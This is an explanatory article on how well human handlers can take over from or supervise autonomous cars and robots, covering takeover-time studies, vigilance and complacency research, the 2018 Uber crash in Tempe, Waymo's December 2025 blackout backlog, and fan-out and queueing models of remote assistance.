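The 2 seconds allowed for a human response in the example is optimistic. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 to take control of a simulated automated car travelling at 70 mph when there was no emergency. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At that speed, the car travels about 60 metres in the shortest time and about 800 metres in the longest. Drivers were slower, and their times varied more, when they had been reading a newspaper than when they had been monitoring the system.

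Someone who takes 25 seconds when nothing is urgent might be much quicker in an emergency. Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed earlier experiments. *Rolling Out the Red (and Green) Carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2019) restates their finding that drivers took a median of 2.5 seconds in urgent situations, and in some cases up to 15. Without time pressure they took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer, depending on what else they were doing.

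*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of results, with 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The standard deviation measures differences between experimental conditions, so it does not show how much individual drivers differ.

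Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same studies:

- Drivers holding a phone or other device took 1.33 seconds longer.
- Drivers with a larger time budget took 1.35 seconds longer, partly because they used the extra time to check mirrors or adjust their seat.
- Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were a full second faster the next time.
- A sound or vibration produced a response 1.41 seconds faster than a purely visual alarm, though few studies tested this.

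The practice effect makes these averages hard to apply to real driving. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, while a driver on a real road may not have had to take over for months. The averages also exclude people who never responded, who are the most likely to crash.

The slowest responses matter most for safety. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) lists results from an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which drivers had 7 seconds to take over. In medium traffic and with no other task, young drivers took 3.3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If these times follow a log-normal distribution, as such data often do, about one driver in 45 would need more than 7 seconds and one in 100 more than 8. Allowing twice the average time would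 then still regularly be too little in a large fleet.

Records from real vehicles can show faster takeovers. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which took 1.14 seconds on average. The people taking over were probably professional test drivers who were already watching the road, so this average is weak evidence of how quickly a passenger who is reading or a handler in another city could take over.

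A remote handler starts with less knowledge than the drivers in these experiments, who were sitting in the car and had seen the road before the alarm. A handler may have been helping a different car in a different city ten seconds earlier, and can't feel whether this one is braking or sliding. Even the remote drivers in Trautmannsheimer and colleagues' simulator drove each route from start to finish, so their results don't measure how long it takes to join an unfamiliar scene partway through. Waymo's "matter of seconds" does come from handlers who join partway through, but it is an average that includes easy questions, such as whether a car is empty.

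### Touching the controls and understanding the scene

A driver can grab the wheel before knowing what to do. Liang and colleagues therefore separate the moment when the hands and feet are ready from the first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10%. Getting the hands ready is close to a reflex and takes about the same time in different situations, but understanding a complicated situation takes longer. Passing these thresholds doesn't prove that the driver understands the situation, since a frightened driver can easily turn the wheel by 2 degrees in the wrong direction.

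Eriksson and colleagues tested the two parts separately. In a simulator, 25 people played the game Angry Birds while their car drove itself at 110 km/h. When the car was 12 seconds from hitting a slow vehicle ahead, the seat vibrated to tell them to take over. Traffic was approaching in the left lane, so sometimes there was room to change lanes and sometimes the driver had to brake. In some trials, the display showed a coloured carpet on the road or an arrow indicating what to do.

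The carpet and arrow displays did not make people react sooner, but they helped people choose correctly more often. Someone who measured only the first reaction would have concluded that the displays were useless. Similar displays might help remote handlers, but a display that relies on the robot's own view of the scene will repeat the robot's mistakes.

The gap between reacting and coping also appears when researchers vary the time budget. In an experiment by Wu, Yao, Deng and Yuan, which Liang and colleagues' review also covers, drivers had 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds to take over. They responded in 2.1 to 3.5 seconds on average, whatever the budget, yet the experimenters recommended 15 seconds. Recommended budgets across the studies in the review range from 5 to 15 seconds. If an alarm comes very early, drivers may see no danger and treat it as false.

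Some drivers respond and still crash. In one study described in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024), some participants braked but could do nothing more to avoid a collision. The paper also cites researchers who found certain situations so hopeless for a driver that they recommended stopping the car automatically, without asking the driver.

Takeover requests can also come far too late. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), two vehicles drifting out of their lane issued takeover requests only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left it. Almost no driver can respond that fast, and a remote handler would barely have received the image by then.

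### When stopping helps and when it is dangerous

Where a robot can safely stand still, a fallback stop gives the handler so much time (T) that their speed hardly matters. Motional relies on this, and told Markey in a letter that remote exchanges typically take place while the car is stationary or moving very slowly.

Stopping in a live traffic lane also limits the time a handler has, because a driver behind may fail to notice the stationary car. Waymo's tool for clearing such a lane moves the car at 2 mph. At that speed, moving 8 metres to the shoulder takes nine seconds, during which traffic at 65 mph covers 260 metres. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the same move would take about two seconds. But with a quarter of a second of delay each way, the car would travel another 2.2 metres before the handler's correction of a mistake could take effect, even if the handler reacted instantly.

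The companies typically say that if a car loses its connection, it pulls over by itself. Markey's office points out that this assumes the car can get off the road without the handler's help. The objection is fair, since a car that called for help because it couldn't find a path may not be able to find one to the shoulder either.

A walking humanoid is off balance for part of every step. If a handler cuts its power mid-stride, it falls, and a robot of adult height hits the floor in about a second. The robot has to use its own balance software to finish the step and then stand still or kneel before it can wait for advice. Even kneeling may be a poor choice if it is carrying a pan of hot water or has a child at its feet.

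A drone with its motors off falls 20 metres in two seconds. Hovering is usually the better fallback, but it lasts only as long as the battery, and a fixed-wing drone cannot hover. In surgery, a robot can freeze safely if its instruments are clear of the patient. If it freezes while holding a needle halfway through tissue, the patient keeps breathing and may bleed around the needle, and pulling it out blindly could cause a tear. Someone in the room must be able to free the instrument by hand.

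In each of these cases, the machine's automatic safety controllers have to choose a safe response before a remote handler can understand the problem.

### Which errors leave enough time for a handler

Handlers can intercept errors that take many seconds to cause harm, if someone or something notices them early. They can also help when the robot can safely hold still after an error. The robot itself has to prevent collisions, falls and slips that are only a second or two away. The times below follow from the speeds and distances given, except for the lane departure time, which comes from the road tests.

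| Situation | Time before harm | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Arm at 1 m/s, half a metre from a worker | 0.5 s | The machine |
| Car drifts out of its lane after a late alarm | About 0.5 s | The machine |
| Child steps out 20 m ahead of a car at 30 mph | 1.5 s | The machine, if it can stop or swerve in time |
| Closed lane begins 200 m ahead of a car at 30 mph | 15 s | A handler, if the car asks at once |
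| Car has stopped for a school bus | None until it moves | A handler who answers correctly |

Whether a handler can catch the closed lane may depend on when the car asks for help. If the car asks only 50 metres before the cones and needs 13 metres to brake, the handler's command must arrive within 37 metres, or 2.8 seconds. Half a second of network delay leaves the handler 2.3 seconds, which is less than the average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found for drivers already sitting in the car. If the car slows to 10 mph before it asks, it takes 11 seconds to cover the same 50 metres, and the handler has a reasonable chance of seeing that the lane is closed.

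## How well people notice errors that no alarm announces

If a self-driving car enters a closed lane without alerting its handler, she has to notice the error herself, and people don't do this reliably. They notice most visible errors when they watch one machine for a few minutes and care about the result, but they miss many more when errors are rare, when they have other work, or when the wrong action looks competent.

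### Sensitivity and threshold

Someone watching a robot for errors can miss a real one or stop the robot when nothing is wrong. Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s for problems such as reading radar screens, explains both mistakes with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell errors from correct actions. Their threshold is how suspicious they have to be before they react.

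Suppose each movement of the warehouse arm arouses some amount of suspicion in the handler. Errors arouse more of it on average than correct actions do, but the two ranges overlap, because glare on an intact bag can look like a leak. If H is the share of errors she catches and F is the share of correct actions she wrongly flags, her sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A handler who guesses will flag errors and correct actions equally often, so d′ is 0. A handler who catches 80% of errors and flags 2% of correct actions has a d′ of 0.84 + 2.05, or about 2.9.

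If the handler starts reacting to weaker signs, she catches more errors but also flags more correct actions, and her sensitivity (d′) stays the same. A manager who tells her to be more careful may therefore only lower her threshold for flagging an action. To raise her sensitivity, the company has to give her a better view of the bags or teach her more about what a leaking bag looks like.

### One error in a thousand

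Even a handler who catches 80% of errors will be wrong about most of the actions she flags if errors are rare. Suppose the arm handles a million bags and makes an error with one in a thousand. She catches 800 of the 1,000 errors and misses 200. She also flags 2% of the 999,000 correct actions, which adds 19,980 false alarms. Fewer than 4% of her flags mark real errors, so she stops the belt about 26 times for every error she catches.

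With a higher threshold, she would avoid most of the false alarms but miss more errors. The table compares three thresholds at the same sensitivity, assuming that both ranges of suspicion follow bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 950 | 50 | About 105,000 | 0.9% |
| Medium | 800 | 200 | 19,980 | 3.8% |
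| High | About 420 | About 580 | About 1,000 | 30% |

The best threshold depends on what the two mistakes cost. She should react only when what she sees is at least β times as likely to come from an error as from a correct action, where

β = (correct actions / errors) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a needless stop costs $2 and a missed error costs $30, β is 999 × 2/30, or about 67. At that threshold she catches only half of the errors, because catching more would cost the warehouse more in needless stops than it saved by preventing errors. A handler who lets many errors pass may thus be responding sensibly to how rare they are. If a miss could injure someone and cost $30,000 on average, she would catch 99% of errors at the best threshold, but she would also interrupt 30% of the correct actions, which few warehouses would tolerate.

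### The clock test and the half-hour decline

This arithmetic assumes that a handler performs equally well throughout her shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first systematic test of that assumption in 1948, after the Royal Air Force asked for help with radar operators who missed targets. His participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, for two hours. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key.

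They caught about 84% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 74% in the second and 72% in the last. A telephone call partway through the watch restored their performance for a while. Psychologists call the drop the vigilance decrement. Later studies found it among people who monitored computer networks for intruders, semi-automated trains and industrial processes.

Researchers disagree about why people notice fewer errors the longer they watch. Tired watchers may become less able to tell errors from normal events (lower sensitivity) or less willing to respond (a higher threshold). Raja Parasuraman reported in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the watcher must compare each one with something held in memory. A handler does this kind of task when watching a fast robot arm and comparing each grip with a remembered normal one.

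A loss of sensitivity is hard to distinguish from a change in threshold because people in these experiments raise so few false alarms. Suppose a watcher at first catches 84% of errors and wrongly reports one ordinary step in a thousand, and later catches only 74% of errors. If only her threshold has changed, her false alarms should fall from about four per hour to about one. This change is too small to measure reliably in one person. If her false alarms seem to stay the same, the calculation will wrongly show a loss of sensitivity.

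The dispute matters in practice because different instructions or rewards might correct a threshold but would not help someone who no longer sees the difference. In either case, a silent failure is probably harder to catch than a double jump. Mackworth's participants knew exactly what to look for, and it appeared about once every 150 steps. If the warehouse arm picks up a bag every five seconds and makes one error per thousand picks, an error occurs about every 83 minutes, and it may look like nothing the handler has seen before.

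### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew a harsher conclusion from the vigilance experiments. She was writing about industrial plants run by automatic controllers, where an operator watched the controllers and took over when they failed. She argued that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators therefore cannot monitor a plant for rare faults, and the plant needs automatic alarms. But then someone has to notice when the alarm system has failed, as the warehouse handler must when the failure detector gives no alarm for a leaking bag.

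Mackworth's figures do not support such a strict limit, since his participants still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals after two hours. Bainbridge's other points do not depend on that limit. Companies install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the controller weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. A controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the controller can no longer do so.

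Operators who rarely intervene also lose the skills they need to do so. They learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the effects, and they forget when they stop. They also need time to grasp the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A remote handler who has to judge an unfamiliar street in a few seconds can't prepare this way.

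A common remedy for inattention was to make operators write down readings at regular intervals, but Bainbridge points out that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need an operator to step in, may require the most investment in operator training. Her paper contains no experiment of its own, so it doesn't establish how large these effects are, though psychologists measured some of them in the following decade.

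### A reliable machine and a busy person

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether people check a machine less when it performs consistently. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system missed some faults, which the participants had to catch.

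For some participants, the system corrected the same share of faults throughout, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. People with the variable system caught 82% of the faults it missed, while people with the constant system caught only 33%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. This suggests that people settle into a level of checking when a machine behaves steadily, but keep looking when its behaviour varies. Robot makers aim for steady behaviour, but achieving it may make errors harder for handlers to notice.

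Participants whose only task was to watch the gauges were very efficient at catching the faults the system missed, however reliable the system was. This is the best experimental evidence for having a handler watch a single robot with no other duties. But the system missed between two and seven faults every ten minutes, so participants had frequent reminders to look. Mackworth's participants also had only one task, but their signals were rarer, and they missed about a quarter of them after the first half hour. A handler whose robot makes one silent error a day is in a worse position than either group.

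Hiring experienced handlers or telling them to stay alert may not solve the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found complacency among both beginners and experts, which simple practice did not remove. They also found that training, instructions and working in a team did not prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for other evidence. This bias leads people to overlook problems the machine has not flagged and to follow wrong advice, so a second handler may repeat the first one's mistake.

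Even a person who keeps watching can understand less than someone who is doing the work. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. When the program failed and people had to continue by themselves, those who had relied on it took longer to decide, and those who had left everything to it had the most difficulty.

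Endsley and Kiris also tested how well people understood the situation. People who had used full automation knew the basic facts about as well as those who had navigated by hand, but they were worse at saying what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris think this is probably because people process information more passively when they watch than when they decide. If so, a camera that shows where a handler is looking cannot show whether she would recognise an error.

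A follow-up, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), tested 30 people on a more demanding control task. While the machine worked, they performed best if it carried out the actions for them, as robots do, but they recovered less well when it failed. These were laboratory tasks with screens and short training, so the percentages do not transfer to warehouses or streets. The general pattern is harder to dismiss because accident investigators have found it too.

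### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was driving itself at about 45 mph with one operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software detected.

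| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating with unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the path; plans to steer around it |
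| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the path; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and begins a gentle slowdown |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The failure was silent until the alert 0.2 seconds before impact, because the system reported no fault in its sensors or software.

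Uber had built in the one-second delay to prevent violent braking for hazards that did not exist. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but she got no alert that an emergency had begun. If the braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision, it did not brake hard to soften the impact. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph, having slowed mostly because of a right turn that the software had planned.

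A camera in the cabin recorded where the operator was looking. While the SUV was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Her final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five, and she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision. She told investigators that she had been using the vehicle's tablet, but its records contain no input from that time.

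The street lights were on and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. That margin is narrow, since drivers in takeover experiments needed an average of 2.7 seconds after an alarm. But about 19 minutes before the crash, when the software sounded an alert because it was disengaging, this operator took control within three seconds.

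Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo feared that their radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes could receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and got the two systems to run together.

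The second safeguard was another person in each test vehicle. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road and another made notes on a laptop. Uber then simplified the note-taking with a tablet and gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to run more vehicles. A colleague in the passenger seat might have seen the woman, and would probably have objected to the operator watching the television show.

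Uber also did little to find out whether its operators were watching. Supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin camera's recordings, and mostly did so after someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. This operator had received a performance award a few months before the crash, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings before it happened.

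The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's weak supervision and its failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors later charged the operator. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and the fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB says humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and calls long periods of distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

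The operator was also deliberately breaking the rules by watching television, so the crash does not show how often a conscientious operator misses a hazard. Mackworth's participants missed signals while looking at the dial, whereas this operator was not looking at the road. A company can use a camera to detect an operator who looks away, but a handler who watches the right screen throughout her shift may still miss signals. The operator's job was also easier in some respects than most remote handling, because she had three weeks of training, one vehicle to watch, a direct view of the road and her own brake pedal.

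### Errors in plain sight

People are much better at noticing a robot's errors when they stand beside it and want something from it. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put an autonomous coffee-making arm in a university hallway for about three weeks. They programmed it to make occasional mistakes, such as leaving out the coffee capsule or the cup, and it also made some on its own. Over 39 orders, the 49 participants experienced 43 errors and reacted visibly to 42 of them. They smiled, talked about the error or leaned in for a better view, and in 44% of cases they tried to help the robot.

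However, a reaction is weaker evidence than a correct report. People smiled at 60% of the errors, but they also smiled when nothing was going wrong in 62% of the interactions. Grimaces were more informative, since they followed 21% of the errors and did not otherwise occur. Some participants also mistook normal behaviour, such as the robot's tight grip on a cup, for errors. The researchers did not ask people to flag errors, so the study gives no false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate participants' sensitivity to errors.

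Participants reacted, on average, 19 seconds after an error first became visible. The standard deviation was 37 seconds, so a few people probably took far longer than the rest. This delay matters little to someone waiting for coffee, but in 19 seconds the warehouse arm would move on to three more bags. Interactions lasted about five minutes, and most people used the robot only once. Of the seven who came back, three began to walk away or look at their phones while it worked. Handlers work for hours with machines they know well, so they resemble these returning customers more than the first-time ones.

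The coffee robot's errors also tended to be obvious, because a missing cup sends coffee over the table. Errors are easier to miss when the robot does the wrong thing smoothly. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people online videos of an arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the bin. In one video the arm instead threw away a reusable thermos and left the bottle on the table. Of the people who saw this video, 42% said yes when asked whether the robot had put the water bottle in the bin.

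Each viewer also bet $2 either on the robot's next attempt or on a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet. The researchers combined the two into a score from −5 (sure of the coin) to 5 (sure of the robot). The score fell by 3.4 points after the arm failed to grip the bottle and by 2.5 after it froze. It fell by only 0.7 after the arm threw away a stapler, and rose slightly after it threw away the thermos. The evidence for a difference between types of failure narrowly missed the standard the team had set in advance. If the difference is real, people lose the least confidence in a robot after errors like throwing objects away, which they most need to watch for.

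Only 26 people saw the thermos video on its own, and some may have counted a thermos as a bottle. They also watched the short clip only once and could not stop the robot. A trained picker who knows the stock would surely do better with familiar products. But a robot outside its known domain may well handle objects that look nearly right, and a remote handler may have only a small camera image to judge them by.

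Viewers also regained confidence quickly after seeing the robot fail. After two more videos in which it succeeded, 95% of all participants bet on it with at least moderate confidence. Two successes are very little evidence of how reliably a robot will work over a shift of a thousand picks.

### Users who checked and still missed the error

People who supervise software agents face a similar problem, and researchers can follow how they check the work in more detail. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which the automatic checks missed. In two others, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers warned all participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not prove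 the code was correct.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the team had results. They left the other 43 in place, and in 34 of those cases they had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so a company cannot find weak supervision by asking handlers how sure they are.

Most misses occurred despite some checking beyond the required automatic test, which participants did in 65 of the 71 cases. These checks were often too general. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill, but a defect made it ignore them. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those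 they did not realise what it meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

A robot handler has a similar difficulty with a bag torn along the underside. The camera image doesn't show the tear, so she would have to suspect one and ask the arm to turn the bag over. The programmers could stop and run a test, and they spent nearly 11 minutes on the tasks in which they caught the defect, compared with six on those in which they missed it. A handler watching a moving arm has only seconds. But soap on a conveyor belt is easier to recognise than a missing line of code, so the 39% could be too low or too high for robots.

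Knowledge of the work seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Even the advanced programmers missed more than four defects in ten, which fits the finding that experts also become complacent. These results suggest that, in a warehouse, someone who has packed soap for years may be a better handler than someone who has watched robots for as long.

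Participants fixed 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. A single miss rate for handlers would be misleading too, because it would depend on which errors the robot made. A company that wanted to know its handlers' miss rate would have to measure it separately for each kind of error, for example by planting test errors.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had worked. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted in the second round, though no more frequent. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain. Most handlers never receive such feedback, because nobody can tell them about a silent failure that everyone missed.

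A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If this holds for robots, a handler who has just seen the arm drop a bag will watch the next one closely but may relax long before the next error, which at a rate of one in a thousand is more than an hour away.

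## How many robots one person can supervise

A person who watches one robot and does nothing else has the best chance of noticing its errors, but then every hour of robot work requires an hour of human work. Companies therefore assign many robots to each handler. The number of robots one handler can supervise at once, called fan-out, depends mainly on how long a robot can run without help and how long each intervention takes.

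### Neglect time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work without anyone's attention. If NT is the neglect time and IT is the time a handler spends on each intervention, then

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Suppose a delivery robot runs for 19 minutes unaided and then needs one minute of help. It takes up one-twentieth of a handler's time, so she can supervise at most 20 such robots. The limit would rise to 39 if the robot could run for 38 minutes unaided, or if she needed only half a minute per intervention. A clearer screen that halves her intervention time can therefore help as much as a robot that runs twice as long unaided. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, likewise conclude that one person can run more robots when the robots can be left alone for longer and need only short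 interactions.

*On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) points out that the formula assumes ideal conditions and ignores false alarms. If each robot also raises two false alarms every 20 minutes, and the handler needs 30 seconds to dismiss each one, then each robot takes up two minutes of her time in every 20, and the limit falls from 20 robots to 10. If she also checks each robot for 15 seconds every five minutes, in case it is failing without raising an alarm, the limit falls to six.

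### Waiting for an answer

A limit of 20 also requires the robots to take turns perfectly, with each one calling just as the handler finishes with the last. Real requests sometimes overlap, and then robots have to wait. In the simplest model of a queue, each robot sends a request every 20 minutes on average, at random moments, and the handler needs one minute on average to answer. With n robots she is busy for a share ρ = n/20 of the time, and the average wait before she turns to a request is

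ρ / (1 − ρ) minutes

The average wait is one minute with 10 robots, four minutes with 16, and 19 minutes with 19. With 20 robots, the queue grows without limit, although the fan-out formula allows that number.

This model assumes that requests are independent, that most answers are short and a few are long, and that one handler takes requests in order without a break. It also unrealistically assumes that a robot keeps sending requests while it waits. If a stopped robot sends no new requests, the average wait is only 0.7 minutes with 10 robots, 1.8 with 16 and 3.1 with 20. But the queue is shorter partly because more of the fleet is standing still. With 20 robots, each would be stopped for about 18% of the time, compared with 5% if help always came at once.

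The minute of help has to include the time the handler needs to understand the scene. If switching between robots adds 30 seconds to each intervention, the average wait with 10 robots in the simple model rises from one minute to four and a half. The wait grows by more than the added 30 seconds because each request also delays the ones behind it.

Larger teams can greatly reduce waiting. If ten handlers share the requests of 160 robots, each has as much work as one handler with 16 robots, but the average wait falls from four minutes to about 12 seconds. A long queue rarely forms, since all ten handlers must be busy first. This is a good reason to put handlers in one large centre, as long as the robots need help at unrelated times.

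### When every robot asks at once

Suppose all 16 robots ask for help at the same time and the handler spends a minute on each. The last robot waits 15 minutes and the average wait is seven and a half, even if no robot asks again before the handler has finished. With 160 robots and ten handlers, the average is still seven and a half minutes. A larger team shortens waits when requests overlap by chance, but not when all the robots ask at once for the same reason.

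Robots in one fleet often need help for the same reasons. They run the same software, so a condition outside one robot's known domain is outside the others' as well. A snowstorm, a street festival or a faulty software update can affect every robot in a city within minutes. A company that plans its staffing around the average number of requests will have too few handlers when this happens.

### The San Francisco blackout

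On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut electricity to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark on major streets. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a handler to confirm that they may go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

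More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. The figure may count some cars more than once, since it would be half of the 3,000 vehicles that Waymo reported two months later for all its cities. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

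The number of requests alone may not explain the backlog. If each of the 7,000 crossings had led to one request, and each answer had taken 30 seconds, the handlers would have had 58 hours of work. About 70 handlers, the number Waymo had on duty two months later, could have done that in 50 minutes. So the cars probably sent many more requests, the answers took much longer, the requests came in sharp bursts, or they reached too few of the handlers.

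In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates about a possible explanation. He has seen companies across the industry use inadequate systems for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests when there are more than the handlers can answer. Such a system can cause delays that grow far longer than the shortage of handlers alone would cause. Pictures from the blackout also showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If one car cannot move until another does, answering the first car's request doesn't help until the second car's request is answered too, and handlers who treat each car separately may answer in an order that frees neither. The simple queue model does not account for waiting robots causing other robots to need help.

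Smith also considers whether the cars rejected every suggestion their handlers could make, or whether the power cut took down the wireless network. Waymo confirmed a backlog three days after the blackout, but its account does not rule out that some cars had these other problems.

City supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026 about the blackout. Waymo apologised and said that the surge of requests had also delayed answers on the phone line that police and firefighters use to get a car out of the way. City officials complained that Waymo had been slow to respond, taking almost an hour in one case.

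Waymo has since updated the software of its whole fleet so that cars receive information about regional power cuts and cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. According to SFCTA, Waymo also told the hearing that it had given hotline staff more training and begun to put urgent problems first. It declined to disclose how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, its ratio of vehicles to remote operators, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Waymo's figures from February imply about 43 vehicles per handler on an ordinary day, but they do not show how many handlers were available during the blackout.

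The software update is probably the most useful of these changes, because it prevents requests that were hardly needed. Waymo introduced the confirmations as an extra precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. During a long backlog, however, the delay can outweigh the benefit of an answer. A car could take this into account if it received data on the length of the queue. The update also means that a car that has misread a junction may cross without a person checking first. It deals only with power cuts, and the next problem to affect many cars at once may be an earthquake or a flood. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, lost communications and blocked roads all at once.

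### Deciding which robot to help first

Triage lets a handler answer the most urgent robots first, though it does not shorten the average wait if every answer takes equally long. If one of 16 stalled cars is blocking an ambulance, a handler who finds that car at once can get it moving in a minute, while one who works in order of arrival may take a quarter of an hour.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a general method for sharing a few handlers among many robots. Some of the same researchers had worked on ThriftyDAgger, in which a robot decides when to call a person. In the new method, software ranks the robots by a priority score at each time step. A handler stays with a robot for a minimum time, so that she doesn't keep switching. After that, she stays if the robot still has high priority, and otherwise moves to the highest-ranked robot that nobody is helping. A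 robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a handler is free.

The method varies with the formula used for the score. The team's preferred version puts robots that have fallen or got stuck first, since they can do nothing until someone resets them. It then ranks robots in situations where several copies of the policy disagree, followed by robots that a trained network rates as likely to get stuck soon. During an initial period, however, stuck robots get no help. The handlers instead control other robots directly, because the fleet's policy learns from what they do.

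To compare versions, Hoque and colleagues introduced a measure called return on human effort:

return on human effort = (M / N) × R / (1 + H)

M is the number of handlers, N the number of robots, R the number of tasks the fleet completes and H the total time handlers spend helping, in units of 100 time steps. If ten handlers and 100 robots complete 500 tasks with 49 units of help, the return is 0.1 × 500/50 = 1. With 24 units of help for the same tasks, the return is 2.

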